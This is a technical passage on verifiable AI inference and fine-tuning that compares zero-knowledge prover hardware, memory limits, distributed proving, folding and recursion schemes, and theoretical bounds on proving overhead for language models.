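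Custom chips (ASICs) take years to develop, and proof systems have changed quickly. Within a few years, many provers moved from elliptic curves to hashes and from 256-bit fields to much smaller ones. Xia and colleagues warn that a chip could be obsolete before it ships, and *FASTAR* (2026), which describes an FPGA design, calls ASICs inflexible. Programmable chips such as FPGAs reduce this risk but are usually somewhat slower.

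A few companies have nevertheless developed proof chips for sale, mainly for blockchains. Fabric's chip has its own instruction set for cryptography, so customers can reprogram it for new algorithms. SecurityWeek reported that Fabric had significant pre-orders from blockchain companies and planned to start production later in 2024. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), the company offers systems with up to 21 chips.

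Cysic's *ZK ASIC Products* claims that its chip is 10 to 100 times as efficient as GPU provers, and lists MSMs, Fourier transforms and modular arithmetic among the operations it speeds up. Sable uses no MSMs, so its gain from such a chip would depend mostly on how well the chip handles sumcheck and lookups.

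## What happens when a proof does not fit on one machine?

Faster chips don't help a prover that runs out of memory. Sable's proof of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B commits to about 6 × 10¹¹ witness values. At 4 bytes each, they take up

6 × 10¹¹ × 4 bytes = 2.4 TB

which is 25 times the memory of the 96 GB GPU that Sable ran on. Encoding doubles the number of values, so keeping the encoded columns as well would bring the total to 7.2 TB.

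More than half of the witness comes from attention. Solberg counts 3.2 × 10¹¹ witness values for four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens and 6.0 × 10¹¹ for one sequence of 16,384. Both have the same number of tokens, but the long sequence has four times as many attention scores, so the extra 2.8 × 10¹¹ values are three quarters of its attention values. Its attention total is therefore about 3.8 × 10¹¹, or 62% of the witness. Doubling the sequence to 32,768 tokens would quadruple the attention values and double the rest, producing a witness of nearly 8 TB.

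### Where memory runs out

Xia and colleagues found that moving data took at most 8% of proving time wherever they could measure it. In their tests, memory mostly determined whether a proof could run. One fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens needed 45 GB by the prover's own count and 56 GB by outside monitoring. That is too much for a 40 GB A100, but the 80 GB version finished the proof in 327 seconds. The same step for a 7-billion-parameter model peaked at 39.9 GB, almost exactly the smaller card's capacity.

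Ordinary memory can run out too. DeepProve needed 60 GB to prove 64 tokens of the small Gemma 3 model, and 260 GB to prove 1,024 tokens. Each additional token added about 0.2 GB, so at the same rate a 16,384-token proof would need about 3.5 TB. DeepProve uses this much memory partly because its numbers are 254 bits long and take up 32 bytes each.

DeepProve's memory use also seems to rise in steps. A prompt of 64 tokens with a reply of 512 needed 254 GB, nearly as much as a prompt of 1,024 tokens, probably because the prover rounds the total length up to a power of two. On the 40 GB card, DeepProve ran out of memory before it reached the prompt. It failed while committing to the model because the table that turns tokens into numbers was too large.

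### Recomputing instead of storing

A prover can discard the witness and recompute it later. Sable does this layer by layer, keeping only the 27 GB of rows that pass between layers.

The same trade is possible inside a single sumcheck. An ordinary prover stores a table of N numbers and halves it after every round, so it handles N + N/2 + N/4 + …, or just under 2N, numbers in total. A prover with very little memory can instead generate the table again for every round and process it in small groups. Suppose the table begins 5, 10, 4, 6 and the first challenge is 2. The first pair becomes 5 + 2 · (10 − 5) = 15 and the second becomes 4 + 2 · (6 − 4) = 8. The prover can add the contribution of 15 and 8 to a running total for the second round, discard them and move on to the next four numbers.

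The prover has to generate the whole table and pass over it once in each round. A table of N = 2³⁰ numbers takes 30 rounds, so the prover handles 30N numbers instead of 2N.

A mixture of the two methods is usually better. At 16 bytes per number, a table of 2³⁰ numbers takes up 17 GB. If the prover has room for only 1 GB, it can regenerate the table in each of the first four rounds, after which the table is a sixteenth of its original size. It then makes one more pass to store this smaller table and continues normally. The total work is about 5.1N, roughly 2.6 times the ordinary amount, using a sixteenth of the memory.

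Commitments differ in how easily a prover can stream them. An elliptic-curve commitment is a running sum, so the prover can add one value at a time. The prover can build a hash tree while storing only one unfinished hash per level. Encoding is harder to stream because each encoded value depends on every number in its column, so the prover has to hold the whole column in memory. Sable's longest columns are 67 MB after encoding.

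Recomputing cannot remove every memory limit. The stage that uses the most memory determines how much the whole proof needs. The prover in *Seal, Then Sample* streams its commitment to the model, but its inference stage still holds integer data as large as the whole model. Sable streams every stage, but a batch of eight 4,096-token sequences was still too large for its GPU.

### Dividing a sumcheck

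The other remedy is to divide the proof among several machines. *Cirrus*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, describes how to do this for a sumcheck, with a coordinator that combines the machines' results.

Take a sum of four products on two machines. Machine 1 holds the pairs (2, 5) and (3, 1), and machine 2 holds (4, 2) and (1, 6). The products add up to 10 + 3 + 8 + 6 = 27. Each machine draws lines through its own numbers and multiplies them:

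- Machine 1: (2 + x)(5 − 4x) = 10 − 3x − 4x²
- Machine 2: (4 − 3x)(2 + 4x) = 8 + 10x − 12x²

The coordinator adds the two polynomials and sends the verifier 18 + 7x − 16x². Its values at 0 and 1 are 18 and 9, which add up to 27 as they should. If the verifier's challenge is 2, machine 1 is left with 4 and −3, and machine 2 with −2 and 10. Both machines send their numbers to the coordinator. The products of the two pairs are −12 and −20, and their sum of −32 matches the polynomial's value at 2. The coordinator can then finish the last round alone.

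Each machine sends only a few numbers per round, however large its share of the table is, but the machines have to wait for one another in every round. On the 32 cloud machines that Wang and colleagues used, a message took 306 microseconds on average. Sable goes through more than 5,200 sumcheck rounds per layer for 4,096 tokens, so waiting for one message per round would add 1.6 seconds to a layer that takes about one second to prove. Only about 630 of these rounds take longer than 100 microseconds to compute. Splitting only those across machines and running the rest on a single machine would reduce the wait to about 0.2 seconds.

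Dividing a proof among machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work, because together the machines still have to process every value. In practice the total rises. A single 8-core machine took more than 110 seconds to prove a circuit with 2²² (about 4 million) gates and ran out of its 32 GB of memory on larger ones. With 32 such machines, Cirrus proved a circuit eight times as large in 39 seconds, or 1,248 machine-seconds in total. If proving time grew in proportion to circuit size, a single machine with enough memory would have needed at least 880 seconds, so the cluster used up to about 40% more machine time.

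### Distributed provers

Commitments can require far more communication than sumcheck. With elliptic-curve commitments, each machine commits to its own share and sends one curve point to the coordinator, which adds the points. DIZK, an early distributed prover, instead divides large Fourier transforms among machines. These transforms combine numbers from the whole computation, so the machines must exchange a lot of data. deVirgo divides a sumcheck efficiently, but the checks for its hash-based commitment also require a lot of data exchange. Pianist, HyperPianist, Hekaton and Cirrus avoid this heavy communication.

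Wang and colleagues compare how the costs grow. In the table, N is the number of gates, M is the number of workers, and T = N/M is the number of gates per worker. The entries leave out constant factors.

| System | Work per worker | Total data exchanged | Can it identify a faulty worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIZK | T log² T | N | no |
| deVirgo | T | N | no |
| Pianist | T log T | M | only if the parts are independent |
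| Hekaton | T log T | M | yes |
| HyperPianist | T | M log T | no |
| Cirrus | T | M log T | yes |

For 2⁴⁰ gates on 128 workers, N is about 10¹², while M log T is only about 4,200. Identifying a faulty worker matters more when strangers rent out their machines than when a provider uses its own. To do this, the Cirrus coordinator keeps the values of the entire circuit in memory, which took 12 GB for 2²⁵ gates.

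These systems prove general circuits, and their speeds don't apply to language models. Cirrus's workers use about 5.4 kB of memory per gate. With one gate for each of the roughly 10¹³ multiplications in a 2,048-token pass through a 7-billion-parameter model, the workers would need about 54 petabytes. A large-model prover can divide the work the same way, but it has to keep sumcheck's shortcut for matrix products.

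The prover can also divide the model by layer. *NanoZK* makes a separate proof for each layer, so different machines can work on different layers at once. The proofs have to use the same values for the rows that pass between layers, which the prover can ensure by committing to those rows. For Sable's 16,384-token proof, each set of rows has 16,384 × 5,120 ≈ 84 million values, while a layer's witness has about 9.4 billion. The extra commitments would therefore add less than 1%.

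Dividing the proof by tokens can work much less well. When *Seal, Then Sample* doubled the context of a 1.1-billion-parameter model from 8 to 16 tokens, proving time rose only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds, because most of the work was on the weights. If two machines each proved half of the tokens, each would have to do all the work on the weights.

DeepProve is the main example of a distributed prover for language models. Its developer, Lagrange, says the system splits an inference into parts, proves them on parallel machines and combines the results into one proof. Gailly and colleagues report that distributed proving reaches 1,855 tokens per minute and reduces the memory each machine needs. They don't specify the model or the number of machines used to reach that speed, which is 10.7 times DeepProve's best single-server speed for GPT-2 and 21.6 times its best for Gemma 3. Since splitting an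 inference doesn't reduce the total work, the cluster must have had the power of at least 11 such servers if the model was GPT-2, or 22 if it was Gemma 3. It is unclear how efficiently the cluster used its machines. DeepProve's documentation lists clusters of GPU workers as a future feature.

Running many provers reliably is a more settled problem, at least for blockchains. *push0* (2026) describes software that assigns proving tasks to machines and recovers tasks when a machine fails. Zircuit, a network that bundles blockchain transactions and proves them together, has used the software since March 2025 for more than 14 million blocks.

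### A cluster for a trillion parameters

Suppose a model has twice as many layers as Qwen2.5-32B and is four times as wide, with four times as many attention heads. Its weight matrices grow in both dimensions, so it has 2 × 4² = 32 times as many parameters, or about 1.04 trillion. The witness grows only in proportion to the layers and the width. For 16,384 tokens it would take up

2 × 4 × 2.4 TB = 19.2 TB

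The weights would add 4.2 TB at 4 bytes each. Holding both would take about 290 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, not counting the space needed for encoded columns or intermediate results.

A prover that recomputes the witness needs far less memory. Sable's GPU memory peaked at 77 GB for this length, so a layer four times as wide would need roughly 310 GB, which fits within the 640 GB of a server with eight 80 GB GPUs. The server would also have to keep 1.04 TB of 8-bit weights and about 0.2 TB of rows between layers in ordinary memory. It would probably need more than that, because weights and rows account for only about 62 GB of the 188 GB that Sable used. The total is about 1.5 TB if the remaining 126 GB doubles with the number of layers, or about 2.3 TB if it grows eightfold with the witness. One large server could prove the whole model layer by layer, and additional servers would mainly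 save time.

With 128 servers, one for each layer, the largest transfers would be the rows passed from one server to the next:

16,384 × 20,480 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.3 GB

A fast data-center link of 400 gigabits per second carries 50 GB per second, so each transfer would take about 27 milliseconds, and all 127 would take about 3.4 seconds. For the final opening, each server would also send a random combination of its columns, which is 2²³ numbers of 32 bytes each, or about 0.27 GB. Altogether the network would carry roughly 200 GB. A prover whose transforms spanned all the servers would instead have to move the encoded witness, about 38 TB.

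This estimate assumes that Sable's design works at the larger size, which would require at least one change. Sums in the wider layers would have four times as many terms and could slightly exceed Sable's prime. The prover would therefore have to split the sums or use a larger field, and both options take more memory.

A mixture-of-experts model would have a much smaller witness. If a trillion-parameter model had the layers, width and active parameters of Qwen2.5-32B, its witness might again be about 2.4 TB. The weights would still take up 1 TB, or 16 GB for each of 64 layers. Adding that 16 GB to Sable's 77 GB peak gives about 93 GB per layer, which is too much for an 80 GB H100 but fits on newer GPUs with 141 GB or more. FlashProve already proves a model 40% as large on an H100, though with much shorter contexts.

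## What do folding and recursion save?

If a prover made a separate proof for each step, a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would leave an auditor with 10,000 files to store and check. In incrementally verifiable computation, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 2008, the prover instead keeps one proof and updates it after every step. After step 500, the proof shows that 500 correct steps lead from the starting state to the current one, and it is about as large as it was after step 5.

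Recursion is the older way to build such a proof. Folding achieves the same with less work per step.

### Proving that a proof passed

A verifier is an ordinary program, so a prover can prove that the verifier accepted an earlier proof. At step 500 of a computation, the prover shows that the step itself is correct and that the proof of the first 499 steps passes verification. Anyone who checks the new proof no longer needs the old one. The prover can also merge proofs in pairs, which turns 1,024 proofs into one after ten rounds.

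Recursion is difficult because the prover has to express the whole verifier in field arithmetic. With elliptic curves, the verifier for a proof about numbers modulo one prime computes modulo another, and imitating the second arithmetic in the first takes many extra operations. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses a common remedy, a pair of curves with the two primes swapped, so that a prover using either curve can efficiently prove the other's verifier.

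With hash-based commitments, much of the verifier's work is hashing. Sable's verifier needs 4.2 million calls to the core of its hash function to check a 4,096-token proof. Hash functions scramble individual bits, and field arithmetic handles bit operations poorly. Solberg's circuit therefore breaks every number into bytes and looks up the results of these operations in tables, which takes 5,344 committed values per call.

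Solberg has built and timed only this hashing part. At the best measured rate, it would add about 5.5 seconds (6%) to the proving time for 4,096 tokens and 12 seconds (3%) for 16,384. The percentage falls because the longer proof takes more than four times as long to make, but checking it requires only about twice as many hash calls.

These percentages are based on 1.3 microseconds per call, which Solberg measured on batches of about 262,000 calls. Batches a quarter of that size took 2.4 microseconds per call, and the paper's abstract gives 2.8. At 2.8 microseconds, hashing would add 13% and 6% instead.

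The estimate also leaves out much of the work. The verifier performs 11 to 17 million multiplications in the large field, and Solberg has no circuit for them yet. The timing excludes the final check shared by all the openings, splitting the verifier into fixed-size circuits, and the further rounds of recursion that would hide the weights and make the proof short. In Solberg's cost model, the whole first round is about 10% of the main proof.

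That is a small overhead for replacing a 135 MiB file, but Solberg had to redesign Sable to keep it that low. The original verifier made 17.8 million hash calls, and proving it would have taken more than a third as much work as the main proof. Recursion adds the least relative overhead when each step is large, because the verifier is then small by comparison. With small steps, proving the verifier can take longer than proving the step itself.

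### Folding two steps into one

A folding scheme merges two statements into one of the same size without proving either, and the prover makes a full proof only at the end. Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla introduced the idea in 2022 with a system called Nova.

Nova writes each step as a list of equations in which the product of two values equals a third. One equation, a · b = c, is enough to show the method. Suppose the first step contains 3 · 5 = 15 and the second contains 2 · 7 = 14. The verifier picks a random weight r, say 10, and the prover adds ten times the second step's values to the first step's:

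- a = 3 + 10 · 2 = 23
- b = 5 + 10 · 7 = 75
- c = 15 + 10 · 14 = 155

The merged values don't satisfy the equation, because 23 · 75 is 1,725 and not 155. Multiplying the two sums has produced cross-products such as 3 · 7, and it has also multiplied the second step by r twice. Nova therefore uses a looser equation with two more numbers:

a · b = u · c + e

An ordinary step has u = 1 and e = 0. The prover merges u in the same way as the other values, which gives 1 + 10 · 1 = 11. The error term e absorbs the cross-products. Writing 1 and 2 for the two statements, multiplying out both sides gives

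e = e₁ + r · t + r² · e₂, where t = a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ − u₁c₂ − u₂c₁

In the example, t = 21 + 10 − 14 − 15 = 2, so e = 20. The merged equation now holds, since 11 · 155 + 20 = 1,725.

The prover can fold another step into this result. Folding in 4 · 6 = 24 with a new random weight of 3 gives a = 35, b = 93, c = 227, u = 14 and e = 77, and the equation still holds, since 35 · 93 = 14 · 227 + 77. The statement consists of five numbers however many steps the prover folds in. In a real system, a, b, c and e are long lists, but they don't get longer with more steps either.

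If the second step had falsely claimed that 2 · 7 = 15, the merged equation would hold only if t were 1 − r, which is −9 when the weight r is 10. The prover has to commit to t before it learns r, so it would have to guess r. In a field of 101 elements, at most two values of r would make the merged equation hold despite the error, and the much larger fields used in practice make the chance negligible. A false step therefore almost certainly makes the merged statement false, and later folds almost certainly keep it false, so one proof of the final statement is enough.

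The verifier receives only commitments to the lists. Elliptic-curve commitments can be added, so the first commitment plus r times the second is a commitment to the merged list. Checking a fold therefore takes only a few curve operations and some hashing. To make the scheme incremental, Nova includes this check in the next step's equations, whereas recursion would need a complete verifier there.

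Hash-based commitments don't add up in this way, so Sable and FlashProve could not adopt Nova's method without changing their commitments.

### The work that remains

Folding saves proving time because the prover performs openings and other checks once at the end instead of at every step. The prover still has to compute every intermediate value and commit to it before each fold, and Nova requires a second commitment to the list of t values, one for each equation.

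Sable's timings give a rough upper limit on that gain. At 4,096 tokens, the pass that computes each layer's witness and commits to it takes 0.26 of about 1.57 seconds per layer. If folding replaced the rest of the work and took no time, proving would be about six times faster. But an elliptic-curve commitment takes much more computation per value than Sable's hashes, so most or all of that gain could disappear.

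Nova's successors reduce the work of folding. HyperNova uses a sumcheck to merge the statements, so the prover no longer commits to cross-products. ProtoStar can fold lookups with an amount of work that doesn't depend on the size of the table, which matters for functions such as softmax. Lattice-based schemes work in smaller fields and still have commitments that can be added together, though the prover must do extra work to keep the merged values small. In all of these schemes, the prover must still commit to each step's witness.

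Folding uses much less memory than holding a whole proof at once. It suits language models well because their layers repeat the same equations with different weights. Sable's 16,384-token witness has about 9.4 billion values per layer. At 32 bytes per value, which is typical of elliptic-curve provers, that many values would take 300 GB for one layer and 19 TB for all 64. A folding prover would need room for the current layer, the merged one and the error terms. But Sable already saves this memory by recomputing the witness instead of folding.

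### Folding within one inference

*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) folds proofs within a single run of a model. It breaks the model into basic blocks, such as additions, matrix products and lookups, and merges the proofs of blocks of the same type. Proofs for thirteen of the twenty block types can be folded, and a compiler rewrites the model to avoid the other seven where possible. The prover still commits to every input, output and intermediate tensor.

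A compiler that rewrites models to suit folding makes their proofs much smaller. The proof for ResNet-50, an image network, shrinks from 200 MB to 85 kB, and the proof for GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, shrinks from 115 MB to 6.5 MB. Proving time falls by a smaller factor, from about 8.4 hours to 1.7 hours for ResNet-50 and from 86 to 23 minutes for GPT-J. The rewritten models also contain fewer operations that take a lot of computation to prove, so folding accounts for only part of these gains.

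A small proof can still take a long time to generate. The proof for 3D-UNet, a medical imaging network with only 19 million parameters, is 1.4 MB, but generating it took six and a half days on a 64-thread server. Checking it took four hours.

ZKTorch's main advance is parallel folding. Mira, the scheme it builds on, adds fresh proofs to a merged proof one at a time. ZKTorch treats a fresh proof as a special case of a merged one, so any two can be combined. Merging 1,000 proofs still takes 999 folds, but the prover can do them in ten parallel rounds. This reduced GPT-J's proving time from 144 minutes to 23, and Llama-2-7B's from 100 minutes to 44 for a single input token.

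Those figures compare two ways of folding, so they don't measure how long the proofs would take without folding. The time to check GPT-J's proof also fell, from 239 to 63 seconds. These times suggest that the client repeats the folds itself, whereas a fully incremental scheme would include those checks in the proof.

Folding probably matters less for speed than the underlying protocol. ZKTorch, which uses folding, takes 599 seconds to prove a GPT-2 inference, while zkGPT, which relies on sumcheck, takes 21.8 seconds. The two ran on different CPUs and possibly with different input lengths, but only a large difference in either could explain a factor of 27.

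### Separate proofs for layers and pieces

*NanoZK* proves each layer separately and does not fold the proofs together. For a 12-layer model they add up to only about 83 kB, so merging them would save little data. Merging could shorten checking, which the paper projects at about six minutes for GPT-2, or 30 seconds on 12 threads. A Nova-style fold could replace the twelve proofs with one, but every layer would need a circuit of the same shape, and the prover would also have to prove the folding checks.

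Most of the times for GPT-2's actual width of 768 are projections:

| Work | Width | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward part of a layer | 64 to 768 | 6.3 s | measured on a CPU |
| Attention part of a layer | 256 | 184 s | measured on a CPU |
| Complete layer | 128 | 94 s | measured on a CPU |
| Attention part of a layer | 768 | 25 s | projected for a GPU |
| Complete layer | 768 | 68 s | projected for a GPU |
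| Twelve layers in sequence | 768 | 14 min | projected for a GPU |
| Twelve layers in parallel | 768 | 2 min | projected for 12 GPUs |

An earlier workshop version of *NanoZK* reported 43 seconds "on GPT-2 scale transformers". In the revised paper, the 43 seconds cover setup and proving for the feed-forward part of one layer. The projection for twelve GPUs assumes the layers don't slow one another down. On a CPU, proving the layers in parallel was only 2.66 times as fast as proving them in sequence, because the processes competed for the same cache.

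Wang uses recursion to handle a far larger model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. The prover cuts each matrix into short segments, proves the segments separately and merges the proofs in pairs. It then merges the results for each component and each layer, until one proof covers the whole inference. The final proof's size and checking time don't depend on the size of the model.

The number of small proofs grows with the model. If each proof covered 10,000 weights, a pass over all of DeepSeek-V3's weights would need about 67 million proofs and nearly as many merges. Wang reduces the repeated work by proving facts about a weight matrix once and reusing the proof in later inferences.

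This reuse may weaken the proof. Wang checks a matrix product by multiplying its entries by different powers of a random number z and adding the results. The check is reliable only if the prover fixes the output before learning z. The proof for the weights depends on z, so reusing that proof seems to mean reusing z. A dishonest prover could then search for wrong outputs that pass.

### Merging 10,000 training steps

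Fine-tuning suits incremental proofs because every step repeats the same procedure. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), Akgül, Borg and colleagues prove each step separately and then merge the proofs in pairs. This is recursion, because each merge proves that two finished proofs are valid, though they call it folding.

Each step's proof includes fingerprints of the model before and after the step. The fingerprint after one step has to match the fingerprint before the next, so a trainer that skipped or reordered steps would produce a mismatch.

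In the smallest configuration with published merging times, proving a step takes 16.8 seconds. Multiplying the figures for one step by 10,000 gives a comparison with the merged proof:

| | 10,000 separate proofs | One merged proof |
|---|---|---|
| Total size | 2.2 GB | 2.6 MB |
| Time to check on a laptop | 76 s | 0.13 s |
| Time to prove, one step after another | 47 h | 47 h, plus 8.7 min for merging |

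Merging makes the proof about 850 times smaller and checking nearly 600 times faster, but proving takes slightly longer. Merging ran on four GPUs and added between 0.3% and 1.2% to the total GPU time, depending on how many GPUs each step's proof used. Even if merging took no time, the trainer would still need the 47 hours to prove the steps, or more machines to prove them in parallel.

The merged proof is twelve times as large as the 220 kB proof of one step. This is somewhat puzzling, because recursion normally keeps a merged proof about as large as a single one, and Akgül and colleagues expect their design to do the same. Xia and colleagues list the size of the fine-tuned model as not reported, so the 47 hours cannot be scaled to a particular model.

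## How low can proving overhead go in theory?

Merging proofs does not reduce the work of proving each step, so lowering the overhead requires proving each step with less work. For a matrix product, the overhead can shrink to almost nothing as the matrices grow. The lowest possible overhead for a whole model therefore depends mostly on the operations between the matrix products.

### Checking a product without repeating it

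In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check a matrix product with far less work than computing it. To check that AB = C, the verifier picks a random column of numbers x and compares A(Bx) with Cx. With the matrices from the earlier 2 by 2 example and x = (1, 10), Bx is (51, 32), and both A(Bx) and Cx are (134, 281). If the prover had reported 28 instead of 27 in C, the second entry of Cx would be 291 and the verifier would reject.

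For n by n matrices, the verifier multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes 3n² multiplications instead of n³. The prover only has to compute C. But the verifier needs all three matrices, so for a language model the prover would have to give the verifier the weights and every layer's activations.

*Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) removed that requirement with the sumcheck from the earlier example. The prover can compute the product by any method, in time T(n), and then needs only O(n²) more time for the proof. The prover uses the verifier's random numbers to combine the rows of A into one row and the columns of B into one column, which takes about n² multiplications per matrix. The sumcheck then runs over only n pairs of numbers. In a chain of products, each sumcheck leaves a claim about the previous matrix, so the prover never sends the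 intermediate matrices.

Thaler's timings on one CPU core show the proof's share of the time halving when the width doubles:

| Matrix width | Product of ordinary integers | Same product in a finite field | Extra time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.17 s | 9.11 s | 0.03 s (1.4% of the integer product) |
| 2,048 | 18.23 s | 73.65 s | 0.13 s (0.7%) |

Computing the product in the field takes four times as long as computing it with ordinary integers. Sable avoids this slowdown because its sums stay below the prime, so the ordinary integer result is already the correct field element.

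Layers of a language model are not square. With m tokens, k inputs and n outputs, the product takes mkn multiply-adds and the proof adds about mk + kn, so the extra work relative to the product is

1/n + 1/m

For 4,096 tokens and a layer with 5,120 outputs, the prover does about one extra multiplication for every 2,300 multiply-adds. For a single token, it does slightly more than one extra multiplication per multiply-add, because it has to go through the whole weight matrix however many tokens the proof covers. The extra work becomes negligible only when one proof covers many tokens.

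### What the prover still has to commit

Sumcheck alone can't handle exponentials and rounding steps, because their outputs are not sums of products. The prover has to commit to each of these outputs and check it with lookups.

In the feed-forward part of a Sable layer, for example, the prover commits to four values at each of 27,648 positions: the rounded gate input, the gate's output, the rounded result of a second matrix product, and the rounded product of the previous two. That makes about 110,000 values per token per layer, roughly half of all the values committed outside attention. Each rounding step also needs about two lookups. In attention, each head adds one committed probability and one lookup for every pair of a token and an earlier token.

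For one 4,096-token sequence through Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg counts 8.3 × 10¹⁰ committed values, excluding the weights, and 1.08 × 10¹¹ lookups. Multiplying by the weights takes 1.33 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds, about 1,600 per committed value.

### Provers that run in linear time

Theorists have mostly asked how proving work grows with the size of a computation. The best possible answer is linear growth, in which proving a computation of size S takes at most a constant times S operations. Thaler's 2013 paper achieved this for circuits with regular wiring, where the best earlier prover took S log S. Later systems extended the result:

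| Result | What the prover does in linear time | What the bound leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Libra (2019) | proves any layered circuit | elliptic-curve work for each committed input |
| Spartan (2020) | proves any list of equations of the form a · b = c | elliptic-curve work for each committed value |
| Brakedown (2023) | proves such equations and commits to the values, with fast error-correcting codes | a proof that grows with the square root of the computation |
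| Orion (2022) | the same, with a much shorter proof | the constant for encoding and hashing |
| Ron-Zewi and Rothblum (2021) | proves any circuit of single-bit gates, counting the prover's own work in such gates too | a fixed chance of accepting a false claim |

The constant factors can be large. Thaler's general prover took 38 seconds for a product of two 512 by 512 matrices, compared with more than two and a half hours for the earlier prover. That was about 6 times as long as evaluating the same circuit without a proof, which took 6 seconds, and about 25 times as long as multiplying the matrices with an ordinary program, which took 1.5 seconds. The special protocol for matrix products avoids most of this overhead because the prover never goes through the circuit's n³ gates.

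Elliptic-curve commitments have a much larger constant. If a prover splits a 256-bit value into 16-bit pieces, it adds about 16 curve points per value. Each addition takes roughly ten 256-bit multiplications, and each of those takes 64 multiplications of 32-bit words. The total is around 10,000 word multiplications per committed value, though small values need far fewer.

Sable takes N log N operations to encode N values, so its encoding is not linear. At its largest column size, this is about 24 small multiplications per value, which take 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds at Solberg's measured encoding speed. Even though Sable encodes its witness twice, a linear-time code could save only about a quarter of what Solberg's cost model allows for committing to a value. With Brakedown's linear-time codes, the encodings of two different messages can also differ in a smaller fraction of positions, so the verifier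 has to check more positions.

Ron-Zewi and Rothblum proved the strongest result of this kind in *Proving as Fast as Computing* (2021). Earlier linear-time provers for arithmetic circuits needed large finite fields, so a computation on single bits would have to represent each bit by a field element many bits long. Ron-Zewi and Rothblum's prover is a circuit of single-bit gates, at most a constant times the size of the original circuit.

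This guarantee is weaker than the one practical systems give. The chance of accepting a false claim can be any small constant, but it does not shrink as the computation grows. If one run had a one-half chance of accepting a false claim, lowering that chance to 2⁻⁴⁰ would take 40 runs and 40 times the work. The verifier must also do work proportional to the whole circuit, either once in a private preparation step or as part of a public check. The result also assumes hash functions that a linear-size circuit can compute.

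Applying the theorem directly to a language model would also lose the shortcut for matrix products, because every 8-bit multiplication would become many gates. Oded Goldreich, commenting on Ron-Zewi and Rothblum, questions the phrase "constant overhead" because describing a general circuit, including which gates connect, takes more bits than the circuit has gates, by a logarithmic factor. A prover that reads this description as input is therefore already larger than linear in the number of gates. This matters less for language models, whose regular layers have short descriptions.

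### Why a constant can still be a large factor

Linear-time theorems bound the number of field operations a prover does, but the server running the model does 8-bit operations on tensor cores. At peak, an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 8-bit multiply-adds per second. Sable's GPU, roughly equal to an H100 for proving, does 3.7 × 10¹¹ multiplications per second in the large field that soundness requires. A prover that did just one of these multiplications for every multiply-add in the model would therefore be about 2,700 times slower than an H100 running the model at peak, even though its theoretical overhead would be constant.

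Even the vanishing part of a matrix product's proof is noticeable on this scale. One extra multiplication per 2,300 multiply-adds would take slightly longer than the product itself if both factors were elements of the large field. In practice, one factor starts out as an 8-bit number, which reduces the work to roughly a quarter. A prover could reduce it further by splitting the large factor into sixteen 8-bit pieces and multiplying them on tensor cores. Either way, this part of the proof adds far less overhead than the committed values do.

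### A floor estimate from Sable's figures

Before building Sable, Solberg estimated how long each kind of proving work would take on an H100:

- 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds to commit to one value, with a code that doubles the data
- 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds for one lookup
- 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds for one term in the equations that the values must satisfy

The cost model reduces the last two for early sumcheck rounds, where the numbers are still small, and adds time for running the AI model and opening the weights.

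In the time it takes to commit to one value, an H100 could do

2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10¹⁵ = 2.3 × 10⁵

multiply-adds at peak. The model itself needs only 1,600 multiply-adds per committed value, so committing alone takes about 146 times as long as the matrix products would at peak speed. Sable's measurements support the price used here. For one layer at 16,384 tokens, the pass that commits and the final passes together take 2.3 seconds for 9.4 × 10⁹ values, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds each, including the time to rebuild the witness.

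The 146 covers only part of the prover's work, yet it is higher than the overhead factor of 50 that Solberg reports. The difference comes from the baseline, because at peak an H100 would finish the matrix products in only 0.13 seconds. The table divides three proving times by three baselines:

| Proving time for 4,096 tokens | H100 at peak, 0.13 s | FP8 prefill, 0.46 s | Integer engine with decoding, 1.86 s |
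|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments only, estimated: 19 s | 146 | 42 | 10 |
| All proving work, estimated: 38 s | 283 | 82 | 20 |
| Sable, measured: 92.5 s | 695 | 201 | 50 |

The estimated number of committed values was accurate to within about 5%, so the gap between the estimated 38 seconds and the actual 92.5 comes from the time per operation. Proving four sequences instead of one adds 161 seconds, or 53.5 per additional sequence, which leaves about 39 seconds that do not depend on the number of sequences. Solberg's estimates imply 36 seconds per sequence and only 1.5 seconds of fixed time, so the fixed part accounts for more than two thirds of the gap.

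Some of that fixed time goes to very short sumcheck rounds. Each layer has about 3,800 rounds that take 12 to 18 microseconds no matter how little data they handle, which adds up to 3 to 4 seconds across all layers. Solberg also found that the GPU sits idle while the CPU prepares small claims, and that larger batches use the GPU better. At 16,384 tokens, most of the remaining gap is in attention. Additions make up about half of the instructions in one large attention step, but the cost model counted only multiplications there.

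The floor applies to Sable's method, and a different method could have a lower one. The linear-time theorems give upper limits on proving work, and none of them shows that overhead must stay far above 1.

### Width, context length and experts

Widening a dense model lowers the overhead because the weights grow faster than the witness, as in the earlier trillion-parameter estimate. Adding layers doesn't change the overhead, because it increases the matrix products and the committed values by the same factor.

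Longer contexts raise the overhead. The earlier comparison of Sable's witnesses for four short sequences and one long one gives an approximate formula for the values committed per token in a context of S tokens:

14 million + 1,400 · S

The table extends this to other context lengths and to a model four times as wide, with four times as many attention heads. It includes the multiply-adds in attention. The factors cover only commitments and are relative to an H100 at peak.

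| Context | Multiply-adds per value, width 5,120 | Factor | Multiply-adds per value, width 20,480 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2,100 | 110 | 8,500 | 28 |
| 4,096 | 1,700 | 140 | 6,700 | 35 |
| 16,384 | 1,000 | 230 | 3,700 | 64 |
| 131,072 | 380 | 610 | 880 | 270 |

In a very long context, almost all committed values are attention probabilities. Each one corresponds to only 256 multiply-adds (128 to compute the score and 128 to use the result), regardless of the model's width. The factor would therefore approach 900 for both models.

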